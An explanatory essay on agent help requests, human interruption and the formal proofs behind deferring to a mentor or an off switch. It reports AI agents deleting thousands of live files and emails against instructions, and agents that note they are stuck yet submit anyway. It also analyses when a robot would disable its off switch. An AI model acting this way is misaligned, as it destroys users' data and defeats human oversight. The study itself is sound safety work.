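# Agent-initiated help requests and human-initiated interruption of AI agents

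## Who starts the handover, and which errors each side can catch

An AI agent is a program that acts on someone's behalf over many steps, such as running commands, moving files or sending messages, with little direct supervision. At some of those steps, a person should decide instead. The agent can start this handover by stopping to ask, or the person can start it by interrupting the agent. A person decides what happens next in both cases, but the two methods depend on different things going right, so they miss different errors.

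Suppose a developer tells an agent to rebuild a test folder, which requires deleting the old one first. The old folder contains several hundred entries that look like ordinary subfolders but are links to the developer's live files, so a delete command that follows the links will destroy the originals. In one scenario, the agent lists the folder, finds that some entries point elsewhere on the disk, and asks whether it may remove them. The developer says no. In the other, the agent notices nothing unusual and starts deleting. The developer, who is watching the log, sees the name of a live folder and presses the stop key.

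In September 2026, a developer reported that the coding agent Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* (2026). Neither a help request from the agent nor an interruption by the developer prevented the loss. The agent mistook Windows junctions, which are pointers to other locations, for actual folders, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* (2026). *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), from the Ukrainian site InternetUA, adds that the developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone, that the ten earlier jobs had gone well, and that the agent reported the damage itself after the deletion. All of this rests on one developer's Reddit post, which has since been deleted.

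In a *help request*, an agent decides to pause and let a person, or a policy already known to be safe, choose or approve the next action. In an *interruption*, a person decides to stop, block or take over from an agent that has not asked for help. *Deference* means letting someone else's decision settle the matter, whichever side started it. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate professional software, has a mode for help requests and a mode for interruptions. In the interruption mode, a human expert watches and takes control on seeing a critical error or a step that may be irreversible. In the help-request mode, the agent has an extra action for calling the expert when it is uncertain. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, reviewed 22 agent systems and valued interruptions because users need not rely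 on the agent to decide when to involve them.

A third arrangement, the *approval gate*, doesn't need either side to start the handover. It is a rule, set in advance, that stops the agent before every action of a listed kind until a person agrees. Claude Code long asked by default before it ran a command or modified a file, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing those prompts on several of its plans with an automated check.

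The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry lists all three mechanisms in one product, with permission rules, clarifying questions from the agent, and a user who can stop the agent at any time.

### What a help request needs

To ask for help, an agent has to recognise its own doubt. In the deletion case the agent apparently had none, and the available measurements suggest that this is common. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) describes a test in which a model judged finished code patches that the same underlying model had written. One GPT model estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but only 35% of the patches worked. With estimates this far off, an agent that asks for help only when its estimate drops below some threshold would ask far too rarely.

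An agent can also notice its doubt without acting on it. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, withheld necessary information from coding agents and gave them a tool for asking. In 45% of the failures they classed under alignment, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted its work anyway. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the percentage may be out of date, but the distinction between detecting a problem and raising it is still useful.

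Sometimes the agent loses the instruction to ask. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting. This worked for weeks on a test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent lost the instruction and began deleting emails.

A request for help also requires someone to be available to answer it. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) lists human availability and reversibility among the factors that a rule for handing over control must take into account, and notes that earlier rules already included delay and the burden of coordination. An agent working overnight can postpone a deletion until morning with little harm, but a car in traffic can't postpone a lane change in the same way.

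The human's answer also has to be sound. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. Adults also answer badly, often because they have stopped reading the question. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the tool's permission prompts. A research vendor also ran a coding study for Anthropic with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

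The figure may be too low for people guarding their own work, because those testers had no code of their own at stake and Anthropic was making the case for replacing the prompts. In the same report, users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval. A plan contains more to disagree with than a single command does, but people evidently still read some questions. An agent that asks rarely, and about something important, may well get better answers than frequent permission prompts do.

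### What an interruption needs

A person can interrupt an agent that doesn't recognise its own mistake. To do so, the person must be watching, recognise the danger in time to act, and have a switch that works.

It is hard to ensure that users keep watching an agent. Some products require the user to supervise directly while the agent handles sensitive pages, but Feng and colleagues warn that these users may grow complacent or distracted. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve regular users of AI tools, one of whom described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background.

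People also miss errors when they are paying attention. The same researchers had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent whose code sometimes contained a plausible defect that the supplied checks did not catch. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they had rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their task was easier than monitoring an agent's commands as they run, because they reviewed finished code and moved on only when satisfied. Skill seemed to help. Self-described advanced programmers resolved 57% of these defects and beginners 17%, though these groups had only seven and six people.

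Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give a theoretical version of the same worry. A supervisor may fail to recognise that a sequence of actions ends in disaster, even one so complicated that the supervisor would never stumble into it alone. A person who watches the agent, or is asked only to approve its plan, has to evaluate a plan that is unfamiliar, whereas a person who chooses the next action only has to act safely.

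An agent can act too fast for a person to interrupt it in time. The coding agent deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, or about 468 a second. If it worked at an even pace, a developer who noticed the problem and stopped it after ten seconds would already have lost more than 4,600 files.

Yue was watching, understood what was happening and had time to act, but she could not stop the agent from her phone. In the post that Willison (2026) reproduces, she says she had to run to her Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb". The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports the loss of hundreds of emails. Even when a stop switch works, its designers have to decide whether the agent should abort at once, finish its current step, or undo what it has just done, a question that Feng and colleagues raise.

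Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts them in a safe state, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The high-risk rules apply to systems listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

### Four cases of a harmful action

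Whether a harmful action is stopped depends on whether the agent doubts it and whether a person notices it. This assumes that an agent in doubt asks for help, that the person it asks answers well, and that a person who notices has the time and means to stop the action.

| | The person notices the danger | The person does not notice |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doubts the action | A help request or an interruption prevents the harm | Only a help request prevents it |
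| The agent rates the action as safe | Only an interruption prevents it | The harm goes through |

The bottom row contains the *confident errors*, which are harmful actions that the agent rates as safe, so it doesn't ask for help. Lowering the threshold for asking moves some of them into the top row, but also makes the agent ask more questions. It doesn't help with actions that the agent rates as entirely safe. Of the two kinds of handover, only a human interruption can catch those, and it depends on a person noticing the problem, as the developer did in the second version of the story.

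The top right cell is the opposite situation. The agent has found the odd entries in the folder, and the developer is at lunch or has skimmed past them. A developer who overlooked the danger may still give a good answer, because the agent's request shows them where to look. Dissanayake and colleagues included tasks in which a failed check came with a comment exposing the defect, and participants readily identified those defects.

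Neither trigger works in the bottom right cell, which is where the 48,218 files belong. An error can land there because the person was looking elsewhere, or because the danger is an *unknown unknown* for both the agent and the human, a possibility that neither has considered. The cell is larger when the two tend to miss the same things. Plausible-looking defects are a bad case, since whatever convinces the agent may also convince the reviewer.

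Trinh and colleagues classify agent runs by whether the agent asked for help and whether it succeeded. They call confident failure, where the agent fails without asking, the dangerous quadrant. In their benchmark, nobody watches the agent, and the "human" is a language model that answers questions, so their results don't measure how many of those failures an onlooker would have stopped.

### The ideas that the proofs use

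In mathematical work on deference, a *policy* is a rule that takes everything the agent has seen so far and returns its next action, or a probability for each of several actions. *Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is. The off-switch game models a robot that can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. The utility in this game is the human's, and the robot has to estimate it. A *mentor* is the person or known-safe policy that an agent can ask for an action.

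The agent also assigns probabilities to hypotheses about the world and updates them as evidence comes in. We can use invented numbers for the test folder to illustrate how this affects whether the agent asks a question. Suppose clearing the folder is worth 1, destroying the live files is worth −10, and leaving everything alone is worth 0. The agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the entries are links, so deleting has an expected utility of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89. Asking a developer who always knows the answer loses 0.2 through delay, so its expected utility is 0.99 − 0.2 = 0.79. Deleting has the higher expected utility, so the agent deletes without asking.

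Now suppose the agent first observes that the entries take up almost no disk space, which is thirty times more likely if they are links than if they are not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, multiplies the odds of links by thirty, from 1:99 to 30:99, which is a probability of about 23%. Deleting is then worth 0.77 − 2.33 = −1.56 and asking is worth 0.57, so the agent asks.

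The *model class* is the set of hypotheses to which the agent initially gives any probability. If the class contains only ordinary folders, links start at probability zero, and multiplying that by thirty still gives zero. No observation will ever make that agent ask about links. This is called *misspecification*. An agent can also make confident errors without it. The agent with the 1% belief would also have deleted the files if it had never checked the disk space, but checking could have corrected its belief. Cohen and Hutter's guarantees depend on the assumption that the truth lies inside the model class.

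### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof applies only to agents and humans that satisfy its assumptions, and it cannot show that a particular coding agent or its tired user does. Experiments can count missed errors because the experimenters planted them. Trinh and colleagues, for example, put 1,131 information gaps into 300 tasks and knew where each one was. But because the errors are planted, experiments give little evidence of how often such errors occur in ordinary work. Field records do cover ordinary work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared the agent's own stops with human interruptions across 500,000 Claude Code sessions and found that Claude paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. A count of stops also omits the most important cell of the table,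 the harmful actions that neither side stopped.

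## Proofs about agents that ask a mentor

Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees learn by trial and error, which goes badly wrong if a single action can do permanent damage. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two actions, a and b. In one possible world, a gives a reward of 1 every time, and b leads to a *trap*, a state where the reward is 0 forever. In another, the two actions swap roles. If the agent cannot tell which world it is in, every rule for choosing between a and b fails in one of them.

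Standard theory avoids this problem by assuming that there are no traps or that the agent restarts after each attempt. Algorithms built on the second assumption keep experimenting, so they eventually enter every trap they come across, which is acceptable in a video game but not in surgery.

An agent can also learn which actions are safe from a mentor who already knows. The proofs below are meant to show that such an agent does little or no irreparable harm and that its query rate (the share of time steps on which it asks) falls towards zero. They differ mainly in what makes the agent ask.

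### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter define an idealised agent that plans for the worst among the worlds it finds plausible. It starts with a probability for each of a countable set of *world-models*. A world-model predicts the agent's next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far and the agent's next action. The agent also has probabilities for a set of *mentor-models*, which are guesses at the mentor's policy. The *value* of a policy is its expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less, on a scale from 0 to 1.

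At each time step, the agent goes through the following procedure:

1. It updates both sets of probabilities by Bayes' rule. It learns about the mentor only from steps on which the mentor chose the action.
2. It ranks the world-models by probability and keeps them, from the top down, until they cover more than a share β of its belief.
3. It works out each policy's value in the least favourable of the models it has kept, and selects the policy for which this worst-case value is highest.
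4. It draws one mentor-model and one world-model at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world.
5. If the result beats its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, it lets the mentor choose the action. It also does so if every policy has a worst-case value of zero. Otherwise it acts on the policy from step 3.

We can apply this to the test folder from the previous section, using new invented numbers and treating the whole future as one decision. Clearing the folder has a value of 0.9 if it holds ordinary subfolders and 0 if it holds links to live files. Leaving it alone has a value of 0.5 either way. The agent assigns a probability of 97% to ordinary subfolders and 3% to links.

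With β = 0.95, the first world-model alone accounts for enough of the agent's belief, so the agent drops the second. Clearing the folder then has a worst-case value of 0.9, and no mentor could do better, so the agent clears it without asking. With β = 0.99, the agent keeps both models. Clearing the folder then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent prefers to leave it alone, which has a value of 0.5.

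Whether this second, more cautious agent asks depends on the draw in step 4. If it draws the ordinary world and a mentor who would clear the folder, that mentor gets 0.9, which is 0.4 better than the agent's own plan. The agent then asks if the margin is below 0.4, which happens 20% of the time with the margin Cohen and Hutter suggest, spread evenly between 0 and 2. If it instead draws a mentor who would also leave the folder alone, that mentor gets 0.5. The agent has nothing to gain by asking, so it doesn't ask, even though it is just as unsure about the links as before.

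Under this rule, an unsure agent avoids the risky action whether or not it asks, and it asks mostly to find out whether the mentor knows of something better. This is quite different from "ask when unsure". Cohen and Hutter added the mentor because a pessimistic agent would never explore on its own. Only the zero condition works like a call for help in danger, since it applies when every available policy might earn no reward in some plausible world.

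### What pessimism guarantees

Cohen and Hutter prove three main results, assuming that the models the agent considers include both the true world and the mentor's true policy.

In the limit, the agent's policy does at least as well as the mentor's, and the probability that it asks goes to zero, but the proofs don't establish how long either takes. Cohen and Hutter would have preferred finite bounds but knew of none for environments this general, apart from bounds on prediction error. They also assume that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum, so the agent can consider zero reward possible but never receives it, and the zero condition applies only finitely often.

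The third result concerns safety and applies to any event E that a program could detect from the history and the agent's next action, within the computing limits set for the world-models. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause E unless the mentor has already done so. The result is attractive because nobody has to describe E to the agent, or even be able to describe it. The same protection covers deleting through folder links, even if the designer has never thought of them.

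The proof relies on an imaginary world-model that copies reality exactly until E happens and then pays nothing forever. It has four steps:

- Before E happens, the copy and the true model make identical predictions. Evidence can't favour one over the other, so the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed.
- The agent's belief in the true model is unlikely ever to fall far below where it started. The chance that it ever falls to one hundredth of its initial value, for example, is at most 1 in 100. The copy's probability therefore doesn't fall far either.
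- The models that the agent drops in step 2 of its procedure have a combined probability of less than 1−β. If the copy's probability is greater than that, the copy must be among the models the agent keeps.
- With the copy in the set, any policy whose next action causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent picks something with a positive worst case, or, if there is no such thing, it asks the mentor.

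The resulting bound is short. Let w be the probability that the agent gives the copy at the start. The probability that the agent never causes E unprecedented and unasked is at least

1 − (1−β)/w.

Suppose w is one in a million and we want 99% safety. Then (1−β)/10⁻⁶ can be at most 0.01, so 1−β can be at most 10⁻⁸. The agent therefore has to consider enough world-models to cover all but a hundred-millionth of its belief.

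One in a million may be too high a value for w. A common kind of prior halves a model's probability for each extra bit in the program that describes it, so a probability of 10⁻⁶ corresponds to a program of about 20 bits, or two and a half characters of text. For a 100-bit program, w is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and 1−β can be at most 8 × 10⁻³³.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could lead for a while first, so that the agent starts with a much higher probability for the true world. This helps, but the ratio between the copy and the true model stays fixed, so no amount of mentoring can raise w above that ratio. If adding "until E happens, then nothing" takes 20 bits, w stays below about one in a million even for an agent that has otherwise learned exactly how the world works.

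Nobody could build the agent as described. Cohen and Hutter say that it is tractable only with a very simple set of models, and they offer it as a target for approximations. They also mention earlier experiments in which an extreme form of worst-case planning did more harm than good.

One of their examples shows how much depends on the words "unless the mentor does it". A mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails a reward of 1/2. The agent learns that heads gives the higher reward and, however high β is, ends up choosing it more than half the time. An observer testing for a slight bias towards heads will therefore, with probability 1, eventually become 99% sure that the choices don't come from a fair coin. If the mentor had made all the choices, the observer would probably never have become that sure.

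The two results seem contradictory, but they are compatible only if the mentor nearly always makes the choice that finally convinces the observer. This is because the observer's becoming 99% sure is an event like any other, and a very pessimistic agent should almost never be the first to cause it. The agent can therefore bring about a situation in which a person's ordinary next action would complete an event, and then hand over to that person. Cohen and Hutter say that we should trust the mentor not to cause a catastrophe, and that trust has to extend to situations that the agent has created and that the mentor would never have got into alone.

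### Asking when models of the mentor disagree

A later agent, defined in Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), comes much closer to asking when unsure. It has no reward and only tries to act as its mentor would. It considers the more probable models of the mentor, and a parameter α sets how improbable a model must be before the agent ignores it. The agent gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the agent asks the mentor with the remaining probability.

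Suppose one model assigns a 70% probability to the developer deleting the folder and 30% to leaving it alone, while another assigns 40% and 60%. The agent then has a 40% chance of deleting the folder, a 30% chance of leaving it alone, and a 30% chance of asking. If the models agreed, it would never ask. The agent is uncertain only about what the mentor would do, so if it correctly predicts the actions of a reckless mentor, it will act recklessly without asking.

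Cohen and colleagues prove more about the falling query rate than the earlier work did. They take the agent's probability of asking at each step, cube it, and add up the cubes over all time. The expected total is finite, and at most

|A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of actions and w is now the prior probability of the true mentor-model. The agent may go on asking forever, but the questions have to become rarer. They also show that an event which would have been extremely unlikely with the mentor in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge, although the bound weakens as time goes on.

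They tested the agent on a simulated travel agency. The mentor chooses restaurant features for three clients, who leave if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator initially considers 531,441 possible mentors. In 20 runs of 32,768 time steps, it asked the mentor for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients want a recommendation on only three eighths of the steps, so it asked for help on about 4% of the steps that required a decision.

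With 17 actions, α = 10⁻¹⁴ and equal prior probabilities for all the mentors, the theorem's bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the sum of cubes over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768 in any case. The proof shows that the rate of questions falls towards zero. Only the simulation indicates how quickly, and it uses a very small world and a mentor who fits the model class perfectly.

The imitator can also serve as a safe reference point for other agents. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers agents that pursue reward while staying close to a trusted policy. If that policy is an ordinary Bayesian imitation of a person, the agent can exploit outlandish actions that the imitation isn't confident enough to rule out. The imitator that asks for help avoids this problem because, with high probability, it never makes an action more likely than the real person would.

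### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Bayesian agents have to calculate probabilities over enormous sets of models. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) use a measure of distance instead. At each step, their agent receives an input, such as a description of the current situation, and either chooses an action or asks the mentor, who then shows what they would do.

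The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout. Keeping this product high is much harder than keeping the average payoff high. An agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per step has practically no chance of getting through a million steps, and even at 1 in a million per step it gets through only 37% of the time. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's overall probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's, and they want regret to go to zero as the number of steps grows. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was.

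To learn from the mentor's answers, the agent has to apply them to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*. Under this assumption, if the agent takes the action the mentor would take for a similar input, instead of the mentor's action for the current input, the payoff changes by at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs.

Even with this assumption, they first prove an impossibility result. If an algorithm's query rate falls to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as the number of steps grows. In that worst case, the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause one.

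A numerical example illustrates the construction behind this. Inputs are points on a line from 0 to 1, and there are two actions. The line is divided into 10,000 sections, and a coin flip decides which action is right in each, so asking about one section tells the agent nothing about the others. Suppose the agent asks 1,000 questions over a million steps. It never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections and can only guess there, so it is wrong on about 450,000 steps. With L = 1, a wrong action carries at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe, and 1 in 40,000 on average. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about e^(−11.25), or roughly 1 in 77,000.

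The harm in this example comes from many small mistakes, which the agent keeps making because the mentor's policy is too complicated to learn from rare questions. No single mistake is serious, so a person watching the agent would have little reason to stop it at any step.

Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies simple enough for an agent to learn if mistakes were harmless. The class must have either finite *Littlestone dimension* or finite *VC dimension*, and in the second case the inputs must also not be too concentrated in a few places. Both dimensions measure how freely the policies in a class can assign actions to inputs. The impossibility example allows any assignment of actions to inputs, so neither dimension has a finite bound.

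Under this restriction, they give an algorithm with two parts. The first keeps a weight for each candidate policy, picks one with probability proportional to its weight, and reduces the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers. The agent gets these answers by asking at random moments, regardless of the input. The second part checks the action that the first part proposes, and the agent asks the mentor unless the mentor has already chosen that action for an earlier input close to the current one.

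The agent still makes confident errors, since it follows its proposed action without asking whenever the situation looks familiar. The theorem holds because the random questions keep these errors few enough, and the distance check keeps the harm from each small enough, that their total harm goes to zero.

When each input is described by n numbers, the number of questions this agent asks in T steps grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Dividing by T gives a query rate of about T^(−1/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. Over a million steps, this rate is 10^(−1), or 0.1, for one-dimensional inputs and 10^(−1/7), or about 0.72, for ten-dimensional inputs. The random questions alone reach these rates, so an agent with ten-dimensional inputs asks its mentor on most steps before it checks whether anything looks unfamiliar.

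The safety bound also weakens as the number of dimensions grows. After a million steps, again ignoring constants and logarithms, it limits the regret to about 0.01 in one dimension and 0.52 in ten. A guarantee that the agent is at most 52 percentage points more likely than its mentor to cause a catastrophe is of little use, and describing a coding agent's situation surely takes more than ten numbers.

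### Environments with no way back

The agent in that model only has to avoid catastrophe. A useful agent also has to get something done, and its actions affect which situations it meets next. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to such agents in environments with infinitely many possible states and no resets.

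In "Heaven or Hell", their version of Kosoy's two-action example, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. They use it to criticise a common measure of success, which compares the agent with a reference policy only from the agent's current situation. An agent in Hell counts as successful by that measure because nothing it does there makes any difference. They say Cohen and Hutter's performance results use this kind of measure, so "at least as good as the mentor" in those results means as good as the mentor would be after taking over from the agent in its current situation. In the extension, the mentor and the agent start from the same state and act separately, and regret is the difference between their total rewards, so the agent in Hell does very badly.

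The proof splits the regret into how much worse the agent's states are than those the mentor would have reached, and how much worse its actions are than the mentor's would be in the same states. Both parts stay small if the algorithm avoids catastrophe well enough, in the earlier sense, whatever the payoffs. The agent uses the same rule for asking as before, at random and when a state is far from anything familiar, and its average regret per step and its query rate both go to zero.

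The rate also falls somewhat faster than before, roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table compares the two bounds, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| | Query rate over a million steps, 1 dimension | Query rate over a million steps, 10 dimensions | Steps needed for a 1% query rate, 1 dimension | Steps needed for a 1% query rate, 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues (2024) | 0.10 | 0.72 | 10¹² | 10⁸⁴ |
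| Plaut and colleagues (2025) | 0.03 | 0.53 | 10⁸ | 10⁴⁴ |

Plaut and colleagues proved these figures for the worst case, and an agent in an easier environment might need far fewer questions. They acknowledge that their bounds barely improve on asking constantly when n is large and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect that giving the agent a set of examples in advance would help a lot, because it would no longer have to cover the whole space of situations with questions. Today's agents start with a lot of prior knowledge, so this may be the most important difference between the model and practice.

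In Kosoy's own solution to the trap problem, the agent asks far less often, but the solution applies only to a much smaller world. The agent considers a finite number of hypotheses, each describing both how the environment works and how the mentor behaves. (Kosoy calls the mentor an "advisor" and asking "delegation".) In every hypothesis, the mentor never enters a trap and has at least some small probability of taking the best action. Occasionally, the agent draws a hypothesis and follows the policy that would be best if it were true. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis it hasn't ruled out. If so, the action must be safe, because the mentor only takes safe actions. Otherwise, the agent asks the mentor.

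Of the rules in this section, this one is the closest to what people usually mean by asking when unsure whether something is safe. The bound on the number of questions grows only as the fourth root of the agent's planning horizon, so a horizon of a million steps gives about 32 questions before constants are included. But the constants grow faster than the number of hypotheses, and a hundred times as many hypotheses makes the bound at least a thousand times larger. The agent also discards hypotheses that become too improbable, so there is a small chance that it discards the true one.

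Here the agent's performance approaches the best possible even with a mediocre mentor, as long as the mentor avoids traps and occasionally takes the best action. Plaut and colleagues show only that their agent approaches the level of its mentor.

### What the mentor has to be like

All of these agents depend on the truth being among the possibilities they consider. Cohen and Hutter's agent needs the true world and the true mentor among its models, the imitator needs the true mentor, and Kosoy's learner needs both within a finite list. Cohen and colleagues admit that this is often infeasible, since no computational model of a person will match the person exactly. A later section covers what happens when the truth is not among the models.

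Plaut and colleagues avoid the need for a complete list of worlds, but they still need a known class of policies that includes the mentor's and a measure of similarity that tracks danger. The agent only needs to know how far the current situation is from those it has asked about, not how the measure works. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has; robots use imperfect ones. For example, if the measure compares names and file counts, a folder full of links looks very much like a folder full of subfolders, so the agent would find it familiar and delete it without asking.

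The mentor has to be safe and has to answer. In all of these models, the answer arrives before anything else happens, and the mentor stays equally careful however many questions it gets. Kosoy and Plaut and colleagues build this in by letting the mentor's action depend only on the current state or input. Cohen and colleagues allow a mentor who changes over time, but their results on unlikely events require that the mentor's behaviour doesn't depend on who chose the earlier actions. A person who grows careless after being asked too often, as the paid testers in Anthropic's study did, breaks that condition. An agent that consults its mentor on half of all steps would probably be relying on someone who has grown careless.

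Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no almost-always-safe mentor exists for a high-stakes application, it may be better to avoid the application altogether. Because mentors can be expensive or impractical at scale, Plaut's *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) considers an agent that has nobody to ask but can abstain from acting when an input looks unfamiliar. If every input is far from anything familiar, however, the agent has no safe way to find out where acting would be beneficial, so it can't learn to do well.

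Finally, nobody in these models interrupts the agent. The mentor acts only when the agent asks, so it makes no difference whether the mentor is watching. The proofs bound the probability of confident errors or the total loss from them, but they don't cover whether a person might notice such an error or whether the agent would let that person stop it.

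## Proofs about agents that can be switched off

In the off-switch game, the best-known mathematical model of an off switch, the human gets a turn only if the robot gives her one. She is therefore closer to a mentor who waits to be asked than to someone who can interrupt at any moment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built the model to find out when a robot that could disable its switch has a reason to leave it alone. They found that the robot has such a reason when it is uncertain about what the human wants. Other researchers have tried to design agents that accept interruption without this uncertainty, by adjusting what the agent values or changing how it learns.

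### The robot moves first

The game has a robot, a human and one action that the robot could take. The action has a utility U for the human. She knows U but can't spell it out. The robot tries to maximise her utility, but it has only a probability for each value that U might have. It chooses between three moves:

- It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling the switch. The payoff is U.
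- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either allows the action, for a payoff of U, or switches the robot off, for a payoff of 0.

Suppose the robot believes the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human never makes a mistake, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

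Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use Δ for the robot's incentive to wait, which is the expected utility of waiting minus that of the better alternative. In the example, Δ is 9 − 4 = 5. This is exactly the expected loss that the human's veto prevents, a 10% chance of losing 50. If the robot had been inclined to switch itself off, waiting would have helped in the opposite way, because the human might have allowed a good action that the robot was about to give up. For a human who never errs, Δ is therefore the smaller of two amounts:

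- the probability that the action is good, times its average benefit when it is good (here 9)
- the probability that the action is bad, times its average harm when it is bad (here 5)

Neither amount can be negative, so the robot never has a reason to bypass such a human. If it gives both possibilities some probability, it strictly prefers to wait. A robot that is 99.9% sure the action is good still gains 0.05 by waiting.

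The veto is worth having for the same reason that free information is. Someone planning a picnic can't expect to do worse by checking the forecast first, since they are free to ignore it. Like the forecast, the human's decision provides information, in this case whether U is positive or negative. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) doubts that real agents would reason this way. An AI agent might not value learning, and even one that does might not be certain that it will learn what we actually prefer.

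The human in this game can press the switch only if the robot has chosen to wait, so waiting is a help request. The game does not model a developer who sees the name of a live folder scroll past and presses the stop key. The robot also cannot act while leaving its switch working, as a coding agent normally does.

The veto also has to depend on U. If the switch were triggered at random half the time, waiting would be worth half of 4, and the robot would do better to act.

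### Humans who make mistakes

If the human makes the wrong decision 40% of the time, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.4 × 50 = 5.4 − 2 = 3.4. Acting is still worth 4, so the robot acts without consulting her. In this example, the robot stops waiting once her error rate exceeds about 36%. If the robot were certain the action is good, any chance of a mistaken veto would be enough to make it act.

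Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a different kind of fallible human. She is *noisily rational*, which means that she errs mostly when little is at stake. She allows an action of utility U with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where β measures how noisy her decisions are. At β = 0 she is always right, and as β grows her decision approaches a coin flip. With β = 25, she wrongly stops the good action in the example 40% of the time, as before, but she allows the bad one only 12% of the time. Waiting is then worth 5.4 − 0.6 = 4.8, so the robot waits. With β = 50, it is worth only 3.6, and the robot acts.

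The same rate of mistaken vetoes can thus lead to opposite decisions, depending on how often the human approves a disastrous action. Noisy rationality assumes better human judgment because its formula treats large mistakes as rare. Approving a destructive command because it looks like the last fifty commands is one such mistake.

For this kind of analysis, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They prove that

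Δ = σ² × S − |μ| × C.

S is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow an action as U rises. C is the probability that she overrules what the robot would have done on its own. The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions track U, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. The robot has more reason to wait when it is less certain about U or when her decisions track U more closely. It has less reason to wait when it expects the action to be very good or very bad.

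A designer can make the robot defer by making it doubt more than the evidence warrants, but can easily add too much doubt. With the human who errs 40% of the time, the robot in the example waits only if it puts the probability of the bad outcome between about 12% and 23%. Below that range it acts, and above it the robot switches itself off. The true probability is 10%. If the designer inflates the robot's estimate to 15%, the robot waits, at an average loss of 0.6 per decision, but if the designer inflates it to 30%, the robot always switches itself off.

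Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off in a version where the robot receives a noisy estimate of the human's preferences. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. This is discouraging for agents that can run any command on a computer, because they have so many possible actions.

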